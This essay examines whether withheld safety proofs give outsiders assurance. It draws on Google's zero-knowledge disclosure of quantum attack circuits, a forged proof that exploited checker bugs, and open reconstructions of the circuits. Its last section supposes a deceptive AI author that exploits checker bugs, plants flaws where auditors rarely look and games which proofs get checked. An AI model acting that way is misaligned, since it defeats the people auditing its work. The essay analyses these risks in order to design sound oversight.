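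The researchers also thought that publishing numbers without evidence could do harm. A cryptocurrency depends on public confidence, so even a false claim that someone can soon break it may damage it. The zero-knowledge proofs were meant to let sceptics confirm the numbers without seeing the circuits. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) adds that Google consulted the US government first, and urges other research teams to follow Google's example.

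Craig Gidney, the co-author who designed the circuits, calls the decision a compromise. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls that he found the improvement about a year earlier and meant to publish it as usual, but others questioned whether that was wise. He thought a code-breaking quantum computer was unlikely within a few years but put the chance above 10 per cent, which is high enough to worry anyone responsible for security.

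### What the proofs established

Google wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit and does four things:

1. It computes a hash of the circuit, which commits Google to that circuit.
2. It uses the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 pseudo-random test inputs, so that Google can't pick inputs the circuit happens to handle well.
3. It simulates the circuit on every input and confirms that it adds points on the curve correctly.
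4. It counts the qubits and the average number of Toffoli gates, and confirms that both are within stated limits.

Each zero-knowledge proof shows that the program finished successfully on a circuit with the published hash. One circuit was limited to 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and the other to 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates.

These limits are for a single point addition, which the full attack repeats many times. The attack processes two 256-bit numbers 16 bits at a time, which would take 32 additions, but known shortcuts remove four. Each of the remaining 28 also needs about 200,000 Toffoli gates to look up a point in a table. With the lookup included, the first circuit needs about 2.9 million Toffoli gates per addition, or 81 million in total, which is within the 90 million that Google announced.

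This is attested testing rather than formal verification. Google's program tried 9,024 inputs out of more than 10¹⁵⁰, while the theorem about the zlib compressor covers every file up to a size limit. Nobody could have proved that the circuits always give the right answer, because their designers saved gates by letting them fail occasionally. Shor's algorithm still works if a small share of the additions are wrong.

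The tests support the claim that each circuit is correct on at least 99 per cent of inputs. A circuit that failed on 1 per cent of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with a probability of 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰. But a circuit that failed on only 0.1 per cent would pass about once in 8,300 attempts. Its author could keep making trivial changes to the circuit, each of which would produce a new set of tests, until a version passed.

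*Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, by the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software, calls the evidence strong but not conclusive. It notes that the proofs covered only the attack's addition step and didn't show how errors build up over 28 additions. It also notes that the estimate of half a million physical qubits assumes engineers can keep error rates low in a far larger machine than anyone has built. Symbolic Software objected that outsiders could verify only the claim Google had chosen, and could not look for mistakes or improvements in the design.

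### A proof of an impossible result

On 17 April, in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, the security company Trail of Bits presented a zero-knowledge proof of a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google's original verification software accepted the proof, even though no such circuit can exist. Adding points involves multiplication, and circuits of this kind can't multiply without Toffoli gates.

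Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's program by finding an input that made it report false resource counts. The cryptography was intact, and his proof correctly showed that the program had finished successfully on some secret input. Google fixed the program and published new proofs for the same two circuits. Each proof comes with a verification key that identifies the program behind it, and the key in Google's revised paper differs from the one that verifies the forgery. Anyone who still uses the old program's key will accept Ryan's proof of an impossible circuit.

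The forgery gave no reason to doubt Google's scientific claim, and Trail of Bits said so. But it showed that the original proofs were weaker evidence than they seemed. Until the bugs were fixed, a sceptic couldn't tell from a proof whether its author had a good circuit or had exploited them, so she still had to trust Google's honesty.

Ryan says he could find the bugs only because Google had published a well-documented simulator and instructions for making proofs. If Google had kept the program secret as well, the bugs would have been just as serious and much harder for outsiders to find. But only Google could repair the damage, because nobody else had the circuits to run the corrected program on.

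The proofs will also eventually stop being reliable evidence. Babbush and colleagues point out that the zero-knowledge system they used relies on elliptic curves, so someone with a large quantum computer could forge a proof without exploiting a bug. This weakness hardly matters for a warning that such computers are coming, but it would matter for a safety claim that people want to rely on for fifty years.

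### Schrottenloher's reconstruction

At the beginning of June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published his own circuits. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) describes two that use about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and roughly a tenth fewer Toffoli gates. He tested the circuits on 10,000 random inputs. Leaving aside the debate about disclosure, he released his code so that anyone could reproduce his result, as had been normal in the field.

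Schrottenloher's main idea is a way to save qubits during division, the most demanding part of adding two points. The usual method, a version of Euclid's algorithm, repeatedly subtracts and halves one pair of numbers while updating a second pair to match. A quantum circuit can't simply erase its intermediate results, so both pairs take up qubits. Schrottenloher's circuit works through the first pair alone and records each decision. Once it no longer needs the space for the first pair, it replays the record on the second.

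According to Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, Google's own team had published this idea in October 2025, in a paper about a different quantum algorithm that also depends on efficient multiplication. Gidney admits that the team knew anyone could work out the secret by combining its earlier papers, and that he hadn't expected the secret to last the year. To keep the circuits secret for longer, Google would have had to withhold research that had nothing to do with breaking codes.

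The secret lasted two months. Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, says it lasted only a few days, but that doesn't fit the dates of the two papers. Nobody had a computer that could run the circuits during those two months, so the delay can't have prevented any thefts. To be useful, the secret would have had to last for years, because Google aims to replace its own vulnerable cryptography by 2029 and other organisations may take longer.

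Schrottenloher's work also gave the public better evidence than the zero-knowledge proofs had. It showed that circuits of about this size are possible, and other researchers could read the design, find mistakes in it and improve it.

### A public contest with Google's checker

Researchers quickly improved on Google's result. The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026) reports that the blockchain company Eigen Labs launched the ECDSA.Fail contest on 30 May, using Google's public verification program. Entrants submitted circuits for adding elliptic-curve points, and the program checked them and calculated the quantum resources they required.

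*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a hundred people took part, many with AI agents that proposed changes, ran the checker and kept whatever lowered the score. The score was the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July the best circuit had 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million gates, which gave it half the score of the better of Google's two circuits.

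That comparison flatters the contest a little, because its rules allowed a circuit to treat one of the two points as ordinary data. In the efficient version of the attack, both points have to be in quantum memory. Long and colleagues therefore adapted the circuit, and the adapted version still costs less than Google's:

| Circuit for one addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | What outsiders can examine |
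|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | Zero-knowledge proof and checking program |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | Zero-knowledge proof and checking program |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Design and code |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Design and code |
| Long and colleagues, adapted | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Circuit, code and record of the search |

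The contest's best circuits build on the same recording idea and on Schrottenloher's version of it, so the contest is not a second independent rediscovery. It shows how fast a published method can improve when a program can score every attempt. The search has continued since, and in October, Ivezic's *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (2026) reported a circuit with 893 qubits that stays within Google's limit on gates.

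AI will probably make rediscovery even easier. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) had language models propose circuits for eight tasks while a separate program checked and scored them. For seven tasks, the models found circuits that used fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best known ones. For the eighth, the kind of division needed for adding points, they found a new design with a better trade-off between qubits and Toffoli gates.

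Ryan used Google's checker to find the bugs in the proofs, and the contestants used it to find better attacks. Google might have preferred to allow one use without the other, but that would be hard because Ryan and the contestants both needed a working program and permission to try as many inputs as they liked.

### Gidney's case for open publication

After Schrottenloher's paper appeared, Gidney congratulated him and gave three reasons why zero-knowledge disclosure would fail for research like this even if earlier papers had contained no clues.

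He argues that secrecy attracts attention. Few people work on quantum computing, and an announcement that Google has a secret method could multiply the number working on that problem by a hundred. His example is the contest, which its organisers created in response to Google's paper.

Knowing that a solution exists also helps. Researchers often give up on a problem because they can't tell whether it has an answer, and Google told them that this one did and how good the answer was. Within days of the announcement, the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson wrote in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that he doubted keeping the circuit secret would make much difference, because other groups might soon find a smaller circuit once they knew there was one.

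Gidney's last reason is that a zero-knowledge proof hides the secret but identifies the people who know it, so a criminal or a government could coerce them. He thinks publishing such a proof would be foolish once quantum computers can run the attack.

He concludes, "We should just publish openly." He is right about these circuits. Google withheld them for two months, when nobody could have used them even if they had been published, and outsiders couldn't examine the design.

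The strongest reply is that companies may instead conclude from this case that they should publish nothing. Ivezic's *The Coming CRQC Blackout* (2026) argues that Google's secret came out because rivals could work from an announcement, exact figures and a series of papers. A laboratory that stays silent gives them none of these. IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking technique, in 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Outside researchers, including Eli Biham, rediscovered it only in the late 1980s.

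Ivezic runs a consultancy that sells advice on quantum threats, but the IBM case supports his point. His other main example is weaker. The British intelligence agency GCHQ kept its invention of public-key cryptography secret for 24 years, but the idea became public much sooner because academics reinvented it.

Ivezic agrees with Gidney that openness is better for defenders. His argument is a prediction about how lawyers and security officials will act, and it supports a modest use for zero-knowledge disclosure. If a company would otherwise say nothing, releasing a proof at least warns people that an attack now takes fewer resources, but it is a poor substitute for publication when the company is willing to publish.

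### What carries over to safety proofs

The forgery is relevant to withheld safety proofs. The program that checks the secret should be public, and experts should have time to attack it before anyone relies on the result.

Rediscovery threatens some parts of a safety proof more than others. A hidden derivation of a public statement most resembles Google's circuits, because other people know exactly what to prove and can use a checker to confirm success. Finding the derivation may be harder than the contestants' task, since a proof checker only accepts or rejects, while the contest's program showed whether each change was a small improvement.

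A world model can be much harder to reconstruct. Schrottenloher needed only published mathematics, but nobody can deduce the cooling rate of a particular tank or the weak points of a particular electricity grid from journal articles. Other biologists might think of the same candidates as those on a hidden list of dangerous DNA sequences, but testing them could require laboratory work instead of a few seconds on a computer. Withholding may therefore work for years in these cases, if the owner hasn't already published the important parts elsewhere.

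Google's statement was also unusually easy to publish. The rule for adding points is exact and public, so outsiders could judge what the program was supposed to test. The statement revealed a little about the design, including that it processed the numbers in blocks, but experts would have expected that. A complete specification for a DNA screen, by contrast, would be too dangerous to publish.

The circuits Google withheld were for an attack. An attack is useful if it works most of the time, so 9,024 successful tests are enough. That many tests would not be enough for a safety claim, which also has to cover the rare failures that a saboteur would look for.

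Incomplete evidence also calls for opposite responses in the two cases. Symbolic Software considered Google's evidence incomplete but still advised its clients to adopt quantum-resistant cryptography in new systems. If the warning was premature, the clients would have spent money too early, but if they ignored a correct warning, thieves could eventually forge their signatures and read their stored messages. When the evidence for a withheld safety proof is incomplete, the cautious response is to hesitate to rely on the design.

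## Whether a withheld proof still gives assurance

How much people should hesitate depends on what assurance is and who has it. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines assurance as the process of justifying a claim that a system will rarely or never cause harm. The justification should make it rational to believe the claim and highly likely that later experience will confirm it. The second can hold even if the first doesn't hold for everyone. The heated tank is equally safe whether or not the neighbours have read the proof, but if they haven't, they may have much less reason than the engineers to believe it is safe.

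### The argument that outsiders get no assurance

A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. A safety proof is better than an expert's opinion because nobody has to trust its author.
2. People can avoid trusting the author only by checking the proof themselves.
3. They can't check a proof that the author withholds.
4. They are therefore left with testimony, which is the word of the author or of somebody the author has let in.
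5. They would have had testimony even if there were no proof, so a withheld proof gives them no assurance.

A safety proof is especially valuable because it removes the need to trust its author, but working on one can also make the design safer. Engineers who try to prove that a tank is safe may discover that its fuse is too large, and they can replace the fuse without publishing anything. Fonseca and colleagues tested verified systems and found no errors in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. So a design with a proof is probably safer than one without, and its neighbours benefit even if they can't confirm that the proof exists.

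Outsiders can sometimes check a withheld proof. A zero-knowledge proof lets them confirm that the derivation is valid without seeing it, and a reading room lets them study the file without taking it away.

Finally, testimony about a proof is better than testimony about an opinion. If a reviewer says that two named checkers accepted a file with a particular commitment, anyone who later gets the file can find out whether that is true, whereas an expert who says that a plant seems safe can always claim later that his judgement was reasonable.

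That leaves the premise that people have to do the checking themselves.

### Relying on other people's checks

Few people check most of what they believe, even in mathematics. In theory, as Greiffenhagen (2023) notes, a reader can replicate a mathematical paper just by reading it. But according to *Why do we believe theorems?* (2014), mathematicians often have no access to the proof of a result and must form a belief about it on indirect grounds.

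Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that if you have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, then you have good reasons to believe the claim, even if you couldn't understand the expert's reasons. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors wouldn't know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. If people could rationally believe only what they had checked themselves, these authors couldn't rationally believe their own result.

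Hardwig adds that a chain of people who take each other's word must end with someone who has the evidence. A withheld proof can meet this condition. The neighbours believe a regulator, who believes a reviewer, who has run the checker and read the world model.

But Hardwig's account also shows a drawback of secrecy. A layperson can reasonably refuse to believe an expert who may be biased, lying or protecting colleagues. Hardwig thinks these suspicions matter less among experts, because they can test each other's arguments and will discover such problems. Withholding a proof puts outside experts in the same position as laypeople. An engineer from another company who might have found a mistake in the world model can only ask whether the reviewers are honest and competent.

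### What the option to check adds

Defenders of publication can accept that most people rely on others to check a proof and still insist that somebody must be free to check it. They argue that authors take more care when anyone might check their work, and that publication lets anyone with a doubt reopen the question.

Mathematicians seem to depend on this freedom. Line Edslev Andersen (2021), in *The Social Epistemology of Mathematical Proof*, attributes the reliability of mathematics partly to the form of proofs, which lets different experts check them step by step, and partly to the custom of accepting a proof only after several experts have checked it. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) explains that experts with different knowledge and preferences check the same proof in different ways, so each report of no errors makes a serious error less likely.

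The point about care is weaker than it looks. In a second paper (1991), Hardwig argued that institutions often fail to punish fraud, so fear of punishment can't explain why researchers are trustworthy. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel 2014) reports Hardwig's conclusion that scientists have to trust one another, which includes trusting one another's character.

Miller and Freiman's *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour* describes a related dispute. One philosopher modelled research as a repeated game in which scientists reward reliable colleagues and punish unreliable ones. A critic replied that some exchanges happen only once, that people don't always know when a colleague has deceived them, and that junior researchers can't retaliate. All three objections apply to a town next to a chemical plant, which gets one plant, may not learn that the reviewers were wrong until there is an accident,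 and has little to threaten them with. For fear of exposure to make an author careful, it probably has to come from legal liability or an escrowed copy that investigators will open after an accident.

The freedom to reopen the question matters more. Kappel thinks trust can produce knowledge if people withdraw it when they meet evidence against the claim or its source. Neighbours of the plant may be willing to do this, but secrecy can stop the evidence from reaching them. Suppose a make of valve turns out to jam. If the world model is published, anyone can check whether it assumes that the valves always close, but if it is secret, the neighbours can only ask the author, who has a reason to say the news makes no difference.

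Outsiders might rely on indirect evidence instead. Miller and Freiman list the kinds that Hardwig's critics mention: several people confirming the same report, signs that the experts are sincere and competent, and a record of successful predictions. But a track record is of little use for rare disasters. If a panel has approved ten plants and none has exploded, the panel may be excellent, or the plants may have been unlikely to explode even if its checks were poor. Boaz Miller adds that, to the recipient, a report based on poor evidence can look exactly like one based on good evidence.

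Machery argues in *Science Without Trust* (2025) that scientists don't need to trust each other. They can instead rely on a colleague, acting on the assumption that she can give well-founded reports and is trying to, without assuming that she has succeeded. His example is a lost hiker who follows a stranger's uncertain directions but asks again when he meets someone else. Machery sets aside the lay public's attitude to science, and this kind of reliance would give the plant's neighbours little assurance. They could conclude only that the plant might be safe, and if a single panel has seen the file, they have nobody else to ask.

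A withheld proof therefore still gives outsiders some assurance. They have testimony about a definite claim, along with any checks they can still make, but they lose much of the chance to find out that the testimony was mistaken.

### Closed checks and public statements

The opposite, closed-check view is that a withheld proof gives assurance if a competent reviewer has seen everything and checked it soundly. How many people read a derivation doesn't affect whether it is valid. Passengers board aircraft without having seen the safety analysis, and few would feel safer if the manufacturer posted it online.

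This is right about derivations, because a sound checker applies fixed rules and should give the same answer in private as in public. It is much less convincing about statements, because no rule determines whether a world model is realistic. A closed audit of the statement is therefore only as good as the few people who carry it out, and outsiders can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one if both report the same conclusion. The verdict on the Skipjack cipher was correct as far as anyone knows, but customers learned how narrow its safety margin was only after the government published the design.

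A middle view follows from this difference: authors should publish the statement and may hide the derivation. Critics can then look for missing hazards and unrealistic assumptions, while reviewers or a zero-knowledge proof check the derivation. For this to work, the published statement must include the assumptions as well as the conclusion. The method of Berrang and colleagues, for instance, keeps the tank's cooling rate and the heater's limit secret, so publishing only the sentence "the temperature never rises more than 3 degrees" would not be enough under this view.

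The four hard cases show where each view works.

The locksmith's proof is the easiest case, because only a lemma about older locks is dangerous. The sceptic is too harsh here, since every locksmith can read the theorem and look for unrealistic assumptions about burglars. Both other views allow the locksmith to hide her derivation, and the public-statement view also explains why she shouldn't hide the theorem.

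For the electricity grid, the dangerous part is the world model, because it would help a saboteur. The public-statement view requires the engineers to publish it, so in practice they will have to depart from that view. They can still publish the promise, the date of the model and the broad types of fault it covers. The public has to accept a closed audit of the details, and the sceptic is right that the public can't test the auditors' judgement. Engineers from a neighbouring grid would make good auditors, because they didn't build the model and a blackout could spread to their grid.

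The drone's specification and the assumptions about wind can be public while its design stays secret. The public-statement view works well if the theorem refers to the design only through a commitment. Someone must still confirm that the drones in the air match that design. A closed check is more acceptable for this than for a world model, because an inspector who compares randomly chosen drones with the plans is answering a factual question.

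DNA screening doesn't fit any of these views well. The specification is a list that nobody should publish, so critics can't read the statement being proved, and a closed check depends on whether a few biologists thought of everything. Outsiders can still confirm that the secret list covers the public control lists, but they have to trust the reviewers about anything beyond that.

### The arrangements compared

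The table describes what people outside the author's organisation get from each arrangement on its own.

| Arrangement | Derivation check | Statement audit | Artefact match | Later correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Anyone can do it | Anyone who knows the field can do it | Anyone who can examine the product can do it | Anyone can reopen the question |
| Trusted reviewer | The reviewer's word | The reviewer's word, limited by what a few people notice | The reviewer's word, if inspections are part of the job | Only if a reviewer gets access again |
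| Tiered review | Depends on the tier | Wider than with one panel, but readers may miss conflicts between tiers | Usually top tier only | Only by readers whose tier includes the mistake |
| Escrow | None before release | None before release | None before release, though a commitment fixes the file | Good for whoever may open the deposit |
| Structured access | Outsiders can run their own checker | Good in a reading room, poor through an automated service | Good for software, poor for physical objects | Possible while access continues |
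| Zero-knowledge proof | Anyone can confirm that a valid derivation exists | Only the public parts | Tied to a committed design, not to the product | Only someone who holds the secret can make a new proof |

Most of these arrangements can replace a public derivation check fairly well, but none fully replaces a public statement audit, because that depends on readers nobody thought to invite. An author can combine several, for example by letting reviewers read the world model, putting a copy in escrow and publishing a zero-knowledge proof that refers to the same commitment.

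Trail of Bits, the company that forged a proof of an impossible circuit, writes that zero-knowledge systems, the best technical substitute for publishing a proof, move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers, proof systems and cryptographers. This shift is worthwhile once enough people have tried to break the verification program.

### Regulators, buyers, neighbours and rival states

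A regulator loses the least assurance from secrecy because the law can entitle it to see the whole file and enter the factory. With that access, it can make all three checks if it has the skills. Bloomfield and Rushby expect regulators of systems that include AI to understand and assess the justification for those systems' safety, not just note that one exists. A regulator that accepts the author's summary has no more assurance than any other reader of it.

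Buyers have less power but can bargain. A hospital can refuse to buy a device unless its own engineers see the world model under a confidentiality agreement. It can also test the device and demand compensation if the device fails. For a buyer, the most useful substitute may be an enclave or an inspection that ties the delivered product to the proof. But a buyer protects its own interests and may not care much about an assumption that matters only to other people, such as those downwind of the factory.

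People exposed to the risk usually can't bargain, and many can't easily move away. The verdict reaches them through several other people, so they especially need to know who the reviewers were, who paid them and what they were not allowed to see, as well as any disagreements among them. Hardwig accepts that laypeople have no way to decide between experts who disagree, and says they should then suspend belief if they can. That is sensible advice about a theory of physics, but a town has to decide whether the plant may open. If the town council learns that reviewers split 12 to 6, as happened with one of the H5N1 papers, it can at least demand a larger safety margin.

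A rival state may trust neither the author nor any reviewer the author would accept. It can check a public statement with its own experts and a zero-knowledge proof on its own computers, so cryptography helps it more than it helps a town. But the author often wants to keep the world model from the rival more than from any other reader, and in that case no arrangement gives the rival a full statement audit. Some rivals may already have the dangerous knowledge. SecureDNA's developers, for example, assume that states can already make whatever DNA they want. If so, showing the file to the rival's experts in a guarded room adds little risk and may convince a government that would never have accepted a summary.

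### An illustration with made-up numbers

Suppose 1,000 safety proofs all have valid derivations, but 100 have a flawed statement, for example because the world model leaves out rain. Suppose also that auditors never reject a sound statement.

A derivation check finds none of the flaws, because each conclusion follows from its assumptions. All 1,000 proofs pass, and 10 per cent of them are flawed.

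A closed audit that catches half the flaws rejects 50 proofs. Of the 950 that pass, 50 are flawed, or 5.3 per cent. A public audit that catches 80 per cent rejects 80 proofs and leaves 20 flawed ones among 920, or 2.2 per cent. In general, if a share *p* of statements is flawed and the audit catches a share *c* of the flaws, the share of flawed statements among those that pass is

*p*(1 − *c*) / (*p*(1 − *c*) + 1 − *p*).

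Nobody has measured these catch rates for safety proofs, but varying them shows what would make secrecy more or less costly.

Two closed audits could nearly match the public one. If each catches half the flaws and their mistakes are independent, 25 of the remaining 925 statements would be flawed, or 2.7 per cent. The share would be higher if the auditors tended to miss the same flaws.

Publication, however, only gives people the chance to audit. If nobody reads the published statements, 10 per cent of them remain flawed, a higher share than after a closed audit by two competent engineers. A small company that posts its proof online may get no comments, so it would do better to also pay someone to read it.

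Public scrutiny can also continue for years. If readers find a tenth of the remaining flaws each year, only about 7 of the 20 are left after ten years, and the share falls to 0.8 per cent. After a single closed audit, the share stays at 5.3 per cent until somebody reviews the proof again.

The figures become much worse if flawed proofs are more likely to be withheld than sound ones, and an author who suspects a mistake has an extra reason to call the file dangerous. If 200 in every 1,000 withheld proofs are flawed instead of 100, the same closed audit leaves 100 flawed ones among the 900 that pass, or 11 per cent. A withheld proof that passed the audit would then be slightly more likely to be flawed than an ordinary published proof that nobody has audited.

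The closed audit misses 30 more flaws per 1,000 proofs than the public one. If one missed flaw in five eventually causes an accident, secrecy leads to 6 additional accidents. Assuming an attack does as much harm as an accident, secrecy is worthwhile only if publishing all 1,000 proofs would lead to more than 6 additional attacks. That many attacks seems unlikely if the proofs cover water tanks, but if they cover pathogen laboratories, a single attack might do more harm than all 6 accidents combined.

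These percentages also limit how much confidence a theorem can provide. Bloomfield and Rushby say that critical computer-controlled systems typically need assurance of less than one failure in a billion demands. A theorem can state a limit that low, but someone who thinks there is a 5 or even 2 per cent chance that the world model is wrong can't be nearly that confident about the system itself.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

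People who oppose secrecy in security often cite a rule from a list of requirements for military ciphers that the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. The rule says that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key should need to be secret. Too many soldiers use a cipher for its design to stay unknown, but an army can replace a leaked key in minutes, while a new design might take years.

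Kerckhoffs's principle limits what security may depend on, but it doesn't require designers to publish. The Skipjack reviewers concluded that the cipher would stay strong even if an attacker knew how it worked, so the government could follow the principle and still keep the cipher classified. An argument for publication also has to assume that outside readers will find weaknesses and that the defenders can then repair them.

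For software this is usually true. Trail of Bits describes the current recommendation as waiting 30 days after a timely patch is released before fully disclosing the details. That schedule sets no disclosure date for a hazard that nobody can patch.

The argument for publication depends on whether defenders can fix a weakness before many attackers can use it, not on whether the weakness is physical. A factory can fit a smaller fuse to a heated tank in an afternoon. A grid operator may need ten years to build another power line, and secrecy could protect the grid in the meantime. Governments can stockpile vaccines against a virus and companies can screen DNA orders, but these measures are slow and incomplete, so knowledge of how to make the virus more dangerous could remain harmful indefinitely.

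The principle extends much further as advice to designers. Suppose publishing the proof about the tank would make the tank unsafe by showing a saboteur that he should attack the heater. The proof must then assume that no well-informed person will tamper with the heater. That assumption belongs in the statement, where an auditor would probably call it unrealistic. A better design would keep the tank safe even if the saboteur had read the proof, perhaps with a fuse inside a locked steel box. An author who wants to withhold a proof for this reason should first have to explain why she can't improve the design.

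This doesn't help when the knowledge threatens something other than the verified design. The new lock may be safe from everyone who reads its proof, while the older locks are not. The drone's design could help someone build a different drone without a boundary, and the DNA list could help someone who uses another supplier or owns a synthesiser. The author can't protect the potential victims by improving her own product. Kerckhoffs offers little guidance here, and the case for withholding the proof is at its strongest.

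### When nobody trusts the AI that wrote the proof

People have fewer reasons to accept testimony when the author is an AI. Hardwig and his critics discuss character, competence, track records and fear of punishment. A human engineer has a reputation to lose and may go to prison for fraud. It is much less clear what would deter an AI system, and a good record on earlier proofs might be weak evidence if the system could tell which ones people would check carefully. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise try to trust AI components in general as little as possible, and surround them with simpler systems that engineers can assure in conventional ways.

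An untrustworthy author makes little difference to the derivation check in principle, because the rules are the same for every author. This is why Tegmark and Omohundro thought that people could accept proofs even from a hostile superintelligence. The zero-knowledge method of Berrang and colleagues offers a comparable guarantee that even a malicious author has only a negligible chance of convincing a sceptic that the committed system meets its specification when it does not.

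These guarantees assume that the checking program has no exploitable bugs. A capable AI system could search for such bugs, as people with AI assistance already have. When the false refutation of the Collatz conjecture got past two checkers, the file was public, and studying it soon revealed the bug. If a zero-knowledge proof had hidden the file, outsiders would have seen only that a checker had accepted it. Hiding the derivation is therefore riskier when the author is untrusted, even if the statement is public.

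The statement audit must be stricter if the AI also drafts the statement. Honest mistakes occur wherever the author was careless, and an auditor has a fair chance of noticing them, but a deceptive author would put a flaw where that auditor is unlikely to look. Suppose that the closed audit from the illustration catches half of the honest mistakes but only a tenth of the planted ones. If all 100 flaws are planted, 90 remain among the 990 statements that pass, or 9.1 per cent, so the audit achieves almost nothing even though the auditors are as competent as before.

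People can avoid much of this problem by writing the specification themselves and letting the AI supply only the derivation. This is realistic for a compression program, but a world model of an electricity grid may be too large for people to write without help. They could ask a different AI system to build a second model from the same measurements and then study every place where the two models disagree. They can do this in secret, so it suits a grid model that the engineers can't publish. The comparison would miss any error that both systems make, and two systems trained on similar data may well make the same errors. The people who compare the models should see the measurements and not only the AI's explanation of them, because a system that can write a misleading model can also write a persuasive argument for it.
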